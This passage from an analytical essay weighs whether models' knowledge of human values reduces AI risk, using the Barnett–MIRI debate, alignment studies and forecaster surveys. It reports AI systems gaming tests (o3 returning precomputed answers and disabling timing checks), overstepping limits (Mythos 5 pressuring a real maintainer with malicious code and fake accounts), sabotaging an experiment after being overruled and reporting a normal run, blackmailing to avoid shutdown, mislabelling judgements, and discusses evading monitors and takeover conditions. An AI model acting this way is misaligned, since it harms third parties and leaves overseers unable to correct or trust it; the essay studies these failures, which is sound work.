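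The argument depends heavily on the standard in step 5, which Barnett defended using Yudkowsky's own writing. The 2007 essay is about the judgements "you would make", which suggests an ordinary person's judgements rather than a moral sage's. Yudkowsky had also written more recently that he called alignment lethally difficult because current techniques could not be expected to produce even an AI that would almost certainly not kill everyone. He said he was not referring to aligning a superintelligence with exact human values.

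Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, asked Barnett how developers would use the function. Barnett said they could ask a capable model whether outcomes were good and use its answers as the reward for training another AI. He gave this general strategy a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction, provided people also solved the problem of making the trained AI adopt the intended goal. But he conceded that a specification as good as a human's might have strange flaws when a system optimised it to the extreme. Developers of superintelligent AI would also still need ways to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The concession about extreme optimisation narrows his conclusion, since several of his critics thought specification was hard because it had to withstand such optimisation.

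### Prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict human judgements. He thought the hard part was shaping an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of values made this harder because developers would have to instill something long and intricate, not just a single fact. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be part of the machine if anyone could build it, but they are no reason to expect that anyone will.

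Barnett answered that Yudkowsky had refuted a claim Barnett never made. This is fair, because Barnett was talking about a function developers could use, and a machine can predict people well without providing one. But Yudkowsky's reply also bears on how useful such a function would be. If nobody can make an AI pursue a chosen goal, a good description of the right goal will not help much.

One participant summarised the disagreement in a way that Barnett accepted. In this summary, Yudkowsky argues that human values are a small target that an AI's preferences are very unlikely to hit by chance. Barnett argues that developers can now describe that target very briefly, by writing a program that queries GPT about what is good.

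Some arithmetic shows how much this would help. Suppose a goal takes *N* binary digits (bits) to describe, and an AI ends up with a goal of that length at random. The chance that it is the right one is

1 / 2ᴺ

If developers have no control over an AI's goals, even a simple goal of 20 bits would come up only about once in a million times. A more complex goal would be even less likely, but developers would fail in either case. If they can control only 20 bits, they can install the 20-bit goal but not one that needs 10,000 bits, so complexity decides whether they succeed. If "do what this model approves of" takes only 20 bits to specify, they can install that instead. Barnett's point therefore matters most if developers have partial control over an AI's goals and very little if they have none.

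Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, explained why a short description might still not be enough. As an AI's picture of the world improves, every goal, good or bad, becomes easier to describe in terms of that picture. What matters is how simple the intended goal is compared with other goals that would produce the same behaviour in training. An AI with almost any long-term goal might behave well in training so that it could pursue that goal later. Hubinger did think language models had taught him something about which goals are relatively simple, but it was prediction that had come to look simple.

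### Whether training corrects wrong goals

Another participant asked why it should be harder to give an AI the right preferences than to give it the right beliefs. Bensinger replied that reality "bites back" when beliefs are false. An AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about economics and biology too, and its mistakes will show. But an AI that does not care about human welfare may predict the economy as well as one that does.

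The commenter 1a3orn objected that this depends on how people train the AI. If half the training examples reward good conduct, training punishes bad conduct as reliably as it punishes factual errors. Training can also become more precise as the AI improves. For instance, if an AI has learned never to lie and applies that rule where lying would save a life, training will correct it further.

Bensinger answered that training acts on behaviour and may not change the goal behind it. Suppose developers want an AI to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe, but it comes to want as many digits of pi as possible. If it believes that making diamonds will help it get more digits, it will make diamonds in training and receive the same reward as an AI with the intended goal. He added that having half of a set of human values creates no pressure to acquire the other half, whereas abilities tend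 to improve together.

1a3orn is right that a false belief and a bad action can both reduce an AI's reward. Bensinger's diamond example shows why that may not be enough, since two AIs with different goals can act alike until circumstances change. Neither disputed that models can judge outcomes. Their exchange was about how an AI comes to care about outcomes, so it does not refute Barnett's claim about specification, but it limits what we can conclude from that claim.

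### The telephone

Critics attacked step 5 most directly by comparing GPT-4 to a telephone. A short program can ask GPT-4 what is good, and an equally short program can dial a random number and ask whoever answers. Nobody thinks the telephone solved part of the alignment problem, and nobody would think so if the program called the local moral philosopher or Paul Christiano instead.

Other participants called this a bad analogy because the person who answers the phone does not know the background to the decision, could not take it all in, and thinks more slowly than the AI that is asking. A language model, however, can be part of the AI itself, with access to the same information and available at every step. One participant compared this to consulting someone as clever as yourself who is plugged into your brain.

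The difference in speed and cost matters for training, because reinforcement learning may need millions of judgements, which a model can supply and strangers on the telephone could not. But people have always been able to ask each other what is good, so access to ordinary human judgement was never the only thing missing. Models have made the answers cheaper and faster to get, and whether that is enough depends on whether the answers are good enough for their intended use.

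Yudkowsky doubted that any such function could work once connected to a powerful AI. In a later exchange with Barnett, he pointed out that a function has to exist somewhere in the physical world, perhaps as a person pressing a button. An AI whose goal is to get the button pressed may learn that drugging the person works as well as pleasing them. Barnett was more hopeful that supervisors could stay in control. He argued that judging work is usually easier than producing it, and that developers can use other AI tools that have no goals of their own to help them check it.

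### Two meanings of "human values"

Soares said he had struggled to see what Barnett was claiming. He thought that answering moral questions as well as a person does is the easy part of value specification. Knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre does not tell you what a superintelligence should aim for. The hard part is finding concepts that remain good when something optimises them very strongly. He thought ordinary people could not do this directly either, though careful people might do it indirectly, such as by describing a process for working out what is good.

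One commenter suggested that Barnett and MIRI were using "human values" in different senses. On this reading, Barnett meant what you learn by asking people what they value and what they would do in various situations. MIRI meant something closer to what Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. GPT-4 could report values in Barnett's sense, but working out values in MIRI's sense would require new moral ideas, and the commenter thought that finding them would be about as hard as making original discoveries in science.

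The suggestion explains a good deal of the confusion and fits the 2008 passage about category boundaries, where Yudkowsky mentioned cases that people would have to argue about. But Barnett answered it well by pointing out that MIRI recommended first building a more limited AI for particular tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, rather than one that would carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes. An Arbital page says that describing such a task adequately might be simpler but would still be difficult, and that aiming for a limited AI might reduce the overall problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". So at least some of the old pessimism applied to a standard well below extrapolated volition.

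The stricter standard used by MIRI's side also predates GPT-4. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a 2014 LessWrong essay, describes searching through possible futures for the one that seems best to a human judge. A strong enough search will find worlds designed to appeal to the judge, which may be terrible in every other respect, while truly good worlds will not have been designed to impress anyone. Soares also recalled that Yudkowsky had long distinguished what people value from what they would give a thumbs-up, though Soares had not looked up the passages.

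Barnett asked Soares for a prediction that could settle the matter, namely something humans could do in specifying values that models would still be unable to do by 2028. Soares instead proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to come up with an idea like extrapolated volition without having read about it. He admitted that this test was only loosely related to the ability in question, so a model's success would not have required him to concede much.

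### What the old texts support

Barnett is right that MIRI's writers called value specification hard. Soares wrote that extracting preferences would be no easy task, Yudkowsky argued at length that human values are hard to describe briefly, and Arbital applies the point even to limited tasks. It is less clear that they thought moral judgements as good as an ordinary person's would be hard to obtain. The agenda's remarks about cats suggest that they expected learning to achieve this in part.

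Whether they called it the main difficulty depends on the text. Yudkowsky's 2008 remark about "the real problem" suggests that they did. An Arbital page titled "Problem of fully updated deference", which Barnett attributes to Yudkowsky, also discusses value identification, and describes an ideal function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return its true value. The page says that having such a function "probably solves the whole problem", though this may refer only to the problem of identifying values. The abstract of Soares's paper and the contraception example point the other way, since both make the point that understanding is not enough. The 2017 talk counts both learning values and making the AI pursue them as critical work.

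These texts present specification as one of two major difficulties. This is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's 2023 statement that he did not think MIRI had ever considered Barnett's kind of function an important part of the problem. His statement is easier to defend if he meant a function only as good as an ordinary person's judgement. Soares explained the emphasis in the old texts by saying that he had often started with the fragility of values because it was the easiest step for a new audience, and had come to the rest of the problem later. This is plausible for talks and introductory essays, but it also means that Barnett read them as their audiences would have.

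The evidence on whether MIRI expected understanding to come late is mostly indirect. Everyone in the dispute agreed that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to understand people, but they disagreed about what would happen before that point. Bensinger's ghost and Bostrom's warning both make most sense if developers have to choose an AI's goals before it can understand an explanation of them. In 2010 Yudkowsky also applauded a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding English. In 2023 he acknowledged that MIRI had not expected GPT-4, adding that the path to an outcome is harder to predict than the outcome.

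So MIRI's writers did expect machines to start understanding people later than they actually did, but this was mostly a background assumption. Barnett guessed that it was partly why they had thought specification so hard. Nobody would have time to use language comprehension for alignment if it arrived just before AGI. If it arrives years earlier, Bensinger's programmers have something like a ghost in the machine after all and can explain what they mean in English, though they still have to make the AI act on the explanation.

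Yudkowsky accepts that language models can count against his views. When the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him in a chat whether GPT-3 was evidence for Christiano's view over his own, Yudkowsky said it was some evidence for the similar view of Dario Amodei, who now leads Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction. By that standard, MIRI should get no credit for predicting language models, but failing to predict how AI would develop does not necessarily mean MIRI was wrong about how hard it is to specify values.

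### Three readers of the same evidence

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara are each 30% confident that value specification is easy. They then all learn that language models well short of AGI can answer everyday moral questions about as well as ordinary people. The numbers that follow are made up to show how their conclusions depend on what they had expected.

Anna thinks the observation had a probability of 0.82 if specification is easy and 0.15 if it is hard. In 1,000 possible worlds that match her starting beliefs, specification is easy in 300 and hard in 700. Models show a good grasp of norms in 246 of the easy worlds (0.82 × 300) and 105 of the hard ones (0.15 × 700). Having seen that grasp, Anna knows she is in one of these 351 worlds, and specification is easy in 246 of them, or about 70%.

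Ben thinks that models would probably have learned to answer such questions from human writing in any case. He gives the observation a probability of 0.75 if specification is easy and 0.48 if it is hard. Out of 1,000 worlds, that leaves 225 easy ones and 336 hard ones, so his probability that specification is easy rises from 30% to 40%. Clara gives the observation the same probability either way, say 0.4, so she stays at 30%.

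| | Probability of the observation if specification is easy | Probability if it is hard | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that it is easy, after the observation | Confidence if models had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.82 | 0.15 | 5.5 | 70% | 8% |
| Ben | 0.75 | 0.48 | 1.6 | 40% | 17% |
| Clara | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 30% | 30% |

Clara's view does not depend on having predicted language models. If she had given the observation a probability of 0.05 in both cases, she would have been very surprised by it, but her estimate would still be 30%. Similarly, Yudkowsky can admit that GPT-4 surprised him and deny that it is strong evidence about the hard part of alignment, as long as he thinks it was about as likely if that part is easy as if it is hard.

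The last column of the table is a useful check on this kind of claim. Clara can stay at 30% only if she would also have stayed there had the model failed. Anyone who would have taken a morally clueless GPT-4 as confirmation that values are hard to specify has numbers more like Ben's. Zvi Mowshowitz applied this check to the dispute in his October 2023 newsletter *AI #33: Cool New Interpretability Paper*. He argued that GPT-4's common sense must be some evidence for Barnett's conclusion, given how people would have reacted if it had lacked common sense. Leike had reasoned in the same way about the success of RLHF.

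Mowshowitz nevertheless thought that Barnett had misunderstood what was going on. Developers train GPT-4 on human feedback, so it gives answers that people are likely to approve of, including common-sense ones. This makes the observation more probable even if specification is hard, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Human feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Alizadeh and colleagues found a good deal of moral knowledge in models trained without it.

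Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) later took a harder line against AI pessimists in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complaining that the AI safety community had no standard argument for them to answer and no single text that united it. The table shows when a charge of unfalsifiability would be fair. Clara's estimate doesn't depend on how models handle everyday moral questions, so she can't cite their mistakes on such questions in her favour. To make her view testable, she would have to name another result that she expects only if specification is hard. Soares's test with text from before 1990 was an attempt at this, though a weak one by his own account.

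Which set of numbers is reasonable depends on what "specification" means. If it means giving developers access to judgements about as good as an ordinary person's, a ratio like Anna's is defensible for someone who had expected this ability to arrive only just before AGI. Ben's is defensible for someone who already hoped, as MIRI did in its agenda, that machines could learn human intentions from data. If it means a description of what is good that a superintelligence could safely optimise, the ratio should be much closer to Clara's, because answers to everyday questions reveal little about whether a model's judgements would stay reliable under that much optimisation. Anna's 70% is her confidence in the first kind of specification, and she would need separate evidence before applying it to the second.

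## Estimating how much knowing human values makes AI safer

If developers can give an AI system judgements about as good as an ordinary person's, the safety they gain depends on how often the system acts on those judgements. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of the harmful actions open to it as wrong. It takes the harmful action in a share *a* of the cases it recognises and in a share *b* of the cases it doesn't. Its overall rate of harmful action is then

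*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

A model's rate of harmful action depends on how often it recognises harmful actions as wrong (*r*), how often it takes them anyway (*a*), and how often it takes harmful actions it doesn't recognise as wrong (*b*). Better knowledge of human values raises *r*, which helps more the further *a* is below *b*. For example, suppose *b* is 50% and *r* rises from 50% to 90%. If the model seldom does what it recognises as wrong (*a* = 5%), its rate of harmful action falls from 27.5% to 9.5%. If recognition hardly changes its behaviour (*a* = 45%), the rate falls only from 47.5% to 45.5%. A moral quiz measures something like *r*. To estimate *a*, researchers have to compare what a model says about an action with what it does.

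### Cheating that the model disowns

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, describes a clear early case. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program it wrote found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated and returned it. The program also disabled the step that would have revealed its true running time.

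METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably thought its exploits were what the user wanted, so it cheated knowingly in only some cases.

o3 rarely cheated on METR's general software tasks, doing so in 0.7% of runs. It cheated more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because it could read the whole scoring function, and on one of those tasks it cheated in every run. METR also tested several additions to one task's prompt, with 20 runs each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of the 20 runs. METR acknowledges that this prompt was contrived, and that a model might treat such tasks as a game in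 which finding loopholes is part of the challenge. But people who attempted the same tasks for money almost never cheated in this way.

Older AI systems cheated out of ignorance. METR's example is a system trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The system had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played. Knowing human intentions could plausibly have stopped a system like that from cheating, but o3 had that knowledge and cheated anyway. As a possible explanation, METR suggests that its tests are more like the settings where reinforcement learning rewards high scores than the settings where training rewards doing what people ask.

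A smaller check on LessWrong, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, also found that o3 cheated the most of five models and often did so when told not to. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (September 2026) reports that modern agents still often cheat, sometimes while mentioning in their reasoning that they were told not to. It also cites a finding that 72% of cheating episodes contained an explicit rationale, which suggests that models often treat an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model that reasons this way may not recognise that the action is wrong when it acts, even if it would say so afterwards. If this was true of o3, METR's question measured knowledge that o3 had but did not use.

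### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) looked for the same gap across a much wider range of values. It combined 12 countries, 11 topics (such as health and religion) and 56 values (such as loyalty and social power) into 7,392 cases. In each case, a model said whether it agreed with the value and separately chose between descriptions of two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. The two answers conflicted in 14–19% of cases, depending on the model.

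The paper calls this a substantial gap, but it looks smaller when compared with chance. Models agreed with roughly three-quarters of the values. If a model's two answers were independent and each agreed three-quarters of the time, they would conflict in 37.5% of cases. The paper's main measure, the F1 score, makes the models look worse because it focuses on disagreement, the rarer answer. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56 and GPT-3.5-turbo 0.18, while the paper expects random guessing to score about 0.3.

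Some of the conflicts aren't failures to act on a value. In one example, a model endorsed loyalty in an American religious group but chose to publicly criticise members it disagreed with rather than give them unwavering support. Plenty of loyal people would do the same. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a forced choice between two actions may oversimplify, and picking an action from a list is also very different from carrying it out. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would do something it recognises as wrong.

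### An attack on a real person

Much stronger evidence came from a security accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt did no real-world harm.

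During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, while a simulator generated responses to its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

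After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked just as often, and with all 16 additions it attacked in every run. In the terms used above, *a* was about as large as *b*. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would do real harm. The one exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it suspected that someone was testing its alignment. The gap between what models said and what they did also depended on the question, and only three models showed a clear gap when asked just whether the maintainer was real.

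An explicit prohibition had much more effect than the facts about the victim. When the researchers added a section prohibiting attacks, Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find even that concerning, but the contrast suggests that the model responded more to what it was allowed to do than to whom it would hurt.

The models' written reasoning offers some clues about why. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit thought about harm. When Mythos 5 considered whether the maintainer was real, it often concluded for bad reasons that they were not. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. Every justification that the researchers classed as clearly invalid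 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a pattern they call motivated reasoning.

The replays can't show whether Mythos 5 recognised the harm and went ahead or never considered whether the action was harmful. If it never considered this, developers might use its knowledge by having a second copy of the model review each risky action, since the model usually answers correctly when asked. Motivated reasoning weakens this safeguard too. After separate incidents of its own, Anthropic had concluded that its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

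### Models that act on their own morals

In 2025 Anthropic reported that in fictional scenarios, models from across the industry would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. In other scenarios they took harmful actions involving corporate espionage and murder. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models by having an AI auditor act out each scenario 20 times per model.

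In one scenario, the founder of a failed company asks an AI agent to tidy up a spreadsheet by removing a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in every run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none, and GPT-5.5 in 13 of 20. In another run, GPT-5.5 identified the deception and refused to help, so it evidently could recognise the fraud, but whether it did so varied from run to run.

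In another scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro believed that an experiment would take away a model's ability to withdraw consent. After its superiors overruled its objections, it secretly replaced a data file with zeros so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported a normal run. It interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. Most of the other models also interfered at least occasionally, but with one exception they told the team. The problem here is that the model did act on a moral concern. A model that cares about its own idea of right and wrong may override what its makers and users intend.

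Lynch and colleagues found the same motive in models that judge other models. They showed the judges transcripts in which an AI system had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the system had complied. The correct label was plainly "non-compliant". When told that training would discourage behaviour labelled "non-compliant", Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of cases, compared with 17% when told that training would discourage behaviour labelled "compliant". In some of the written reasoning, the judge acknowledged the refusal and then mislabelled it to protect behaviour it approved of.

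This complicates Barnett's proposal, described earlier, that developers use a model's answers to train other systems, because it requires models to report their judgements honestly as well as to have good ones. Defining the labels more strictly reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 7%, largely because it then declined to give a label, which is a safer way to object. Models from other companies made far fewer errors, but the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models care about, such as mass surveillance and the welfare of AI systems. They had also searched for failures throughout, so their figures don't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

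### Learning what the grader wants

A model may also use its understanding of people to please whoever scores it. This is hard to test, because users and graders usually want the same thing. If researchers convince a model that its grader likes a certain style of code and it starts writing in that style, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. To separate these explanations, Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained models on invented documents that taught them that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another, then checked whose wishes the models followed.

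In tests using this method on versions of o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, later versions sided more with the grader. The run included no safety training, so the result does not show how finished products behave, but it does show that more training of this kind can make a model more likely to pursue a high score when that conflicts with what people want. So *a* may rise as developers add more reinforcement learning, even while *r* improves.

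### Training that draws on moral knowledge

Knowing human values may nevertheless make it easier to train a model to care about them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, argues this in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025) by contrasting AI training with evolution. Natural selection could not make people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently people had no concept of genetic fitness. Language models, however, acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in their development. A model can have these concepts without being motivated by them, but having them early makes it more likely that they will shape its motives. The older arguments of Bensinger and Bostrom assumed that an AI's goals would be fixed before it understood human values.

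In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models using such concepts. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved results on that test but not on separate audits. A plausible explanation is that advice training engaged a general understanding of right and wrong, while direct training mostly taught the model to handle one kind of scenario.

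*Alignment is not solved*, Leike's essay of January 2026, describes improvement on a larger scale. Anthropic's best overall measure at the time, which Leike calls very imperfect, used an AI auditor to tempt a model into misbehaving and a second model to judge the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 in November was better still. A modest set of example answers, training prompts and synthetic data reduced the rate of blackmail-type failures to "essentially 0". Leike also gives evidence that the models had not merely become better at noticing tests. When Anthropic removed some training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and less misaligned.

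Some of the AISI researchers who later investigated Mythos 5 had found encouraging results in April 2026, when they looked for research sabotage in four leading models. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, reported no confirmed cases, though some of the models often refused tasks.

Mythos 5 attacked the software maintainer after these improvements, and Lynch and colleagues found the new failures in models released after Anthropic had nearly eliminated the old ones. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's alignment training carries over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Moral knowledge thus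 seems to restrain models fairly well in situations like those they have trained on, but much less well when they are pursuing a goal far into a hard task. A catastrophe caused by AI would more likely begin during such a task.

### Harmful uses of the same knowledge

Knowing what people value also makes it easier to manipulate them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion also takes fluency and a command of facts, so only part of this ability comes from knowing people's values. Persuasiveness matters for catastrophic risk because a misaligned system might need to convince people to give it access to something or to leave it running.

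The same understanding helps a model tell evaluators what they want to hear. Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. So far, models have not been good at hiding what they have done. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists real cases where agents overstepped their instructions. Of these, 25 also involved deception, but no agent in those 25 effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. METR warned in 2025 that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. A model that understands its overseers well has a better chance of finding those ways.

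Moral knowledge also makes it easier to produce a model with bad values. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment. Taylor and colleagues showed in 2025 that training on low-stakes cheating could lead to new forms of cheating and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. One possible explanation is that a model that has learned what a good character is like has also learned what a bad one is like, and a few examples are enough to move it from one to the other. Leike writes in a footnote that making an equally clever and capable evil version of Claude "would be pretty easy".

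Prompts alone can change how a whole group of agents behaves. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a community of 25 agents, all running on GPT-4o, that worked in shared factories and had to consume about one unit of resources a day to survive. Prompts that steered every agent away from benevolence made the community collapse quickly, while prompts that steered them towards it kept the population stable. Changes to the values that mattered most also led to deception and power-seeking. The simulation is a toy, but it illustrates that whoever writes the prompts can use a model's understanding of benevolence to make it act more or less benevolently.

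### The dispute over alien motives

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that knowing human values will not determine what AI systems want. As Carlsmith presents their argument, training rewards behaviour and leaves the AI with whatever drives happened to produce it, probably many strange and inhuman ones. With so many drives, at least one will probably be open-ended, so that the AI can always get more of what it wants by using more matter and energy. Once such a system is powerful enough, it will take the resources that people need to live.

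Carlsmith agrees that the motives of AI systems may well be strange, and he grants that a superintelligence optimising hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world with almost nothing of value. But he thinks developers only need systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power, not a system that people could safely let run the universe, and that this leaves much more room for error. An image classifier makes mistakes that no person would make and is still reliable enough for many uses.

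He also objects that an AI may have some desire for power and still not try to take it. His main considerations fit a simple inequality. An AI would attempt a takeover only if

*p* × *G* > *I* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

where *p* is its chance of success, *G* is how much more it would get of what it wants than by behaving well, *I* is its aversion to the methods it would have to use, and *F* is how much it dreads failing. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares treat a takeover as practically free. That makes *p* close to 1 and *I* close to 0, so even a tiny *G* is enough. For AI systems of intermediate ability, which he hopes will do much of the research on aligning their successors, he sees no reason to assume this.

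Knowledge of human norms matters here mainly through *I*. A model that refuses to lie, coerce or break into computers needs a good idea of what counts as each, and a better idea leaves fewer loopholes. Carlsmith discusses the standard worry that a system pursuing a goal will look for the nearest route that its rules do not block. With enough routes available, it might find one that breaks no rule anyone has thought of. The comparison with image classifiers is also weakest here, because a planner with a strong reason to get around its own rules would search for gaps in them, while ordinary photographs aren't chosen to fool a classifier.

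The failures seen so far fit Carlsmith's picture better than the one in the book. Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer to finish its assigned task, and Gemini sabotaged the experiment over a moral objection that many people would understand. Neither failure involved an inhuman long-term goal. But the Mythos 5 attack also showed how weak *I* can be, since the model attacked a third party just for a test result. Carlsmith himself thinks that relying on strange, smarter-than-human systems to turn down power "seems extremely dangerous".

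### What current models leave untested

Evan Hubinger thinks that current models are pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he says he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on careful reflection over what a median human would want. He remains very worried because he believes the hard parts of alignment are still to come.

One problem is overseeing systems that are smarter than their overseers. People can currently read a record of what a model did and see whether something went wrong, so developers can find failures and correct them through training. Nobody can do this reliably when the actions are too complex for people to understand. Leike makes the same point when he says his field is still working "on easy mode". Another problem is detecting a misaligned character that stays hidden. The misaligned characters found so far were easy to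 detect because their intentions appeared in the model's written reasoning.

Hubinger worried most about training on long projects in the real world, such as running a company for profit. Such work rewards gathering resources and influence. A system that acquired long-term goals this way might fake good behaviour, as he had warned in his reply to Barnett, and its training scores would then no longer correct those goals. He thought developers had done little such training so far but were clearly moving towards it.

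Critics replied that each generation of models can help supervise a successor that is only slightly more capable, so developers never face the whole problem at once. Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope, but he feared that the gap between generations would widen and that a misaligned model could pass its own goals on to its successor. Whether the gap is widening depends on how one measures ability, since the length of tasks models can complete has grown exponentially while other measures have risen linearly.

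According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher David Dalrymple finds current models better aligned than he expected, but his lowest estimate of the existential risk from AI is still 5%.

### The size of the effect

Hubinger's estimates show roughly how far the good news has moved one well-informed pessimist. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophic misalignment at 5–10% from pre-training itself, 10–15% from reinforcement learning that brings out a bad character, and 20–25% from training on long projects. By the time of his essay he had lowered the first to 1–5%, and he gave no new figures for the others. If we leave those unchanged, take the middle of each range and treat the three risks as independent, the chance that at least one proves catastrophic falls from about 37% to 34%, or by roughly a twelfth. Hubinger did not do this calculation. His revision also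 rests on something broader than models' grasp of norms, namely that models trained only to predict text have remained predictors and have not become agents with goals of their own.

Other starting points justify a larger reduction in estimated risk. Someone who had blamed half of the risk on developers' inability to convey what people value, and who now thinks such failures half as likely, should lower the total by about a quarter. This is easiest to defend for someone who expects the first powerful systems to resemble current assistants, because training has worked best on those. It is harder to defend if they expect the systems to work alone for weeks towards a measurable goal, since evidence from o3 and Mythos 5 suggests that *a* stays high in that kind of work.

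Both figures leave out manipulation, deception of evaluators and the ease of producing a malicious model. No study has measured how much these add to the risk of catastrophe. For someone who starts from Hubinger's view and expects only a small benefit, the added risk could plausibly cancel it.

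## Estimating the effect on timelines, and of timelines on risk

Language models' grasp of norms raises estimated risk through timelines only if it is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner and powerful AI is more dangerous when it comes sooner. Forecasts moved sharply once language models became fluent, but the grasp of norms probably accounts for only a small part of the move. Whether an earlier arrival is more dangerous is still disputed, and there is little direct evidence on either side.

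### How far AI researchers' forecasts moved

The longest series of comparable forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group where Katja Grace has led surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023.

The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) calculated from the 2016 answers a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) puts the 50% date at 2060 for the 2022 survey and 2047 for the 2023 one. The date moved one year earlier in the six years from 2016 to 2022, which included the release of GPT-3, and thirteen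 years earlier in the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that machines can outperform people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who think the "what you ask for, not what you want" problem is at least very important | 39% | 58% | 54% |

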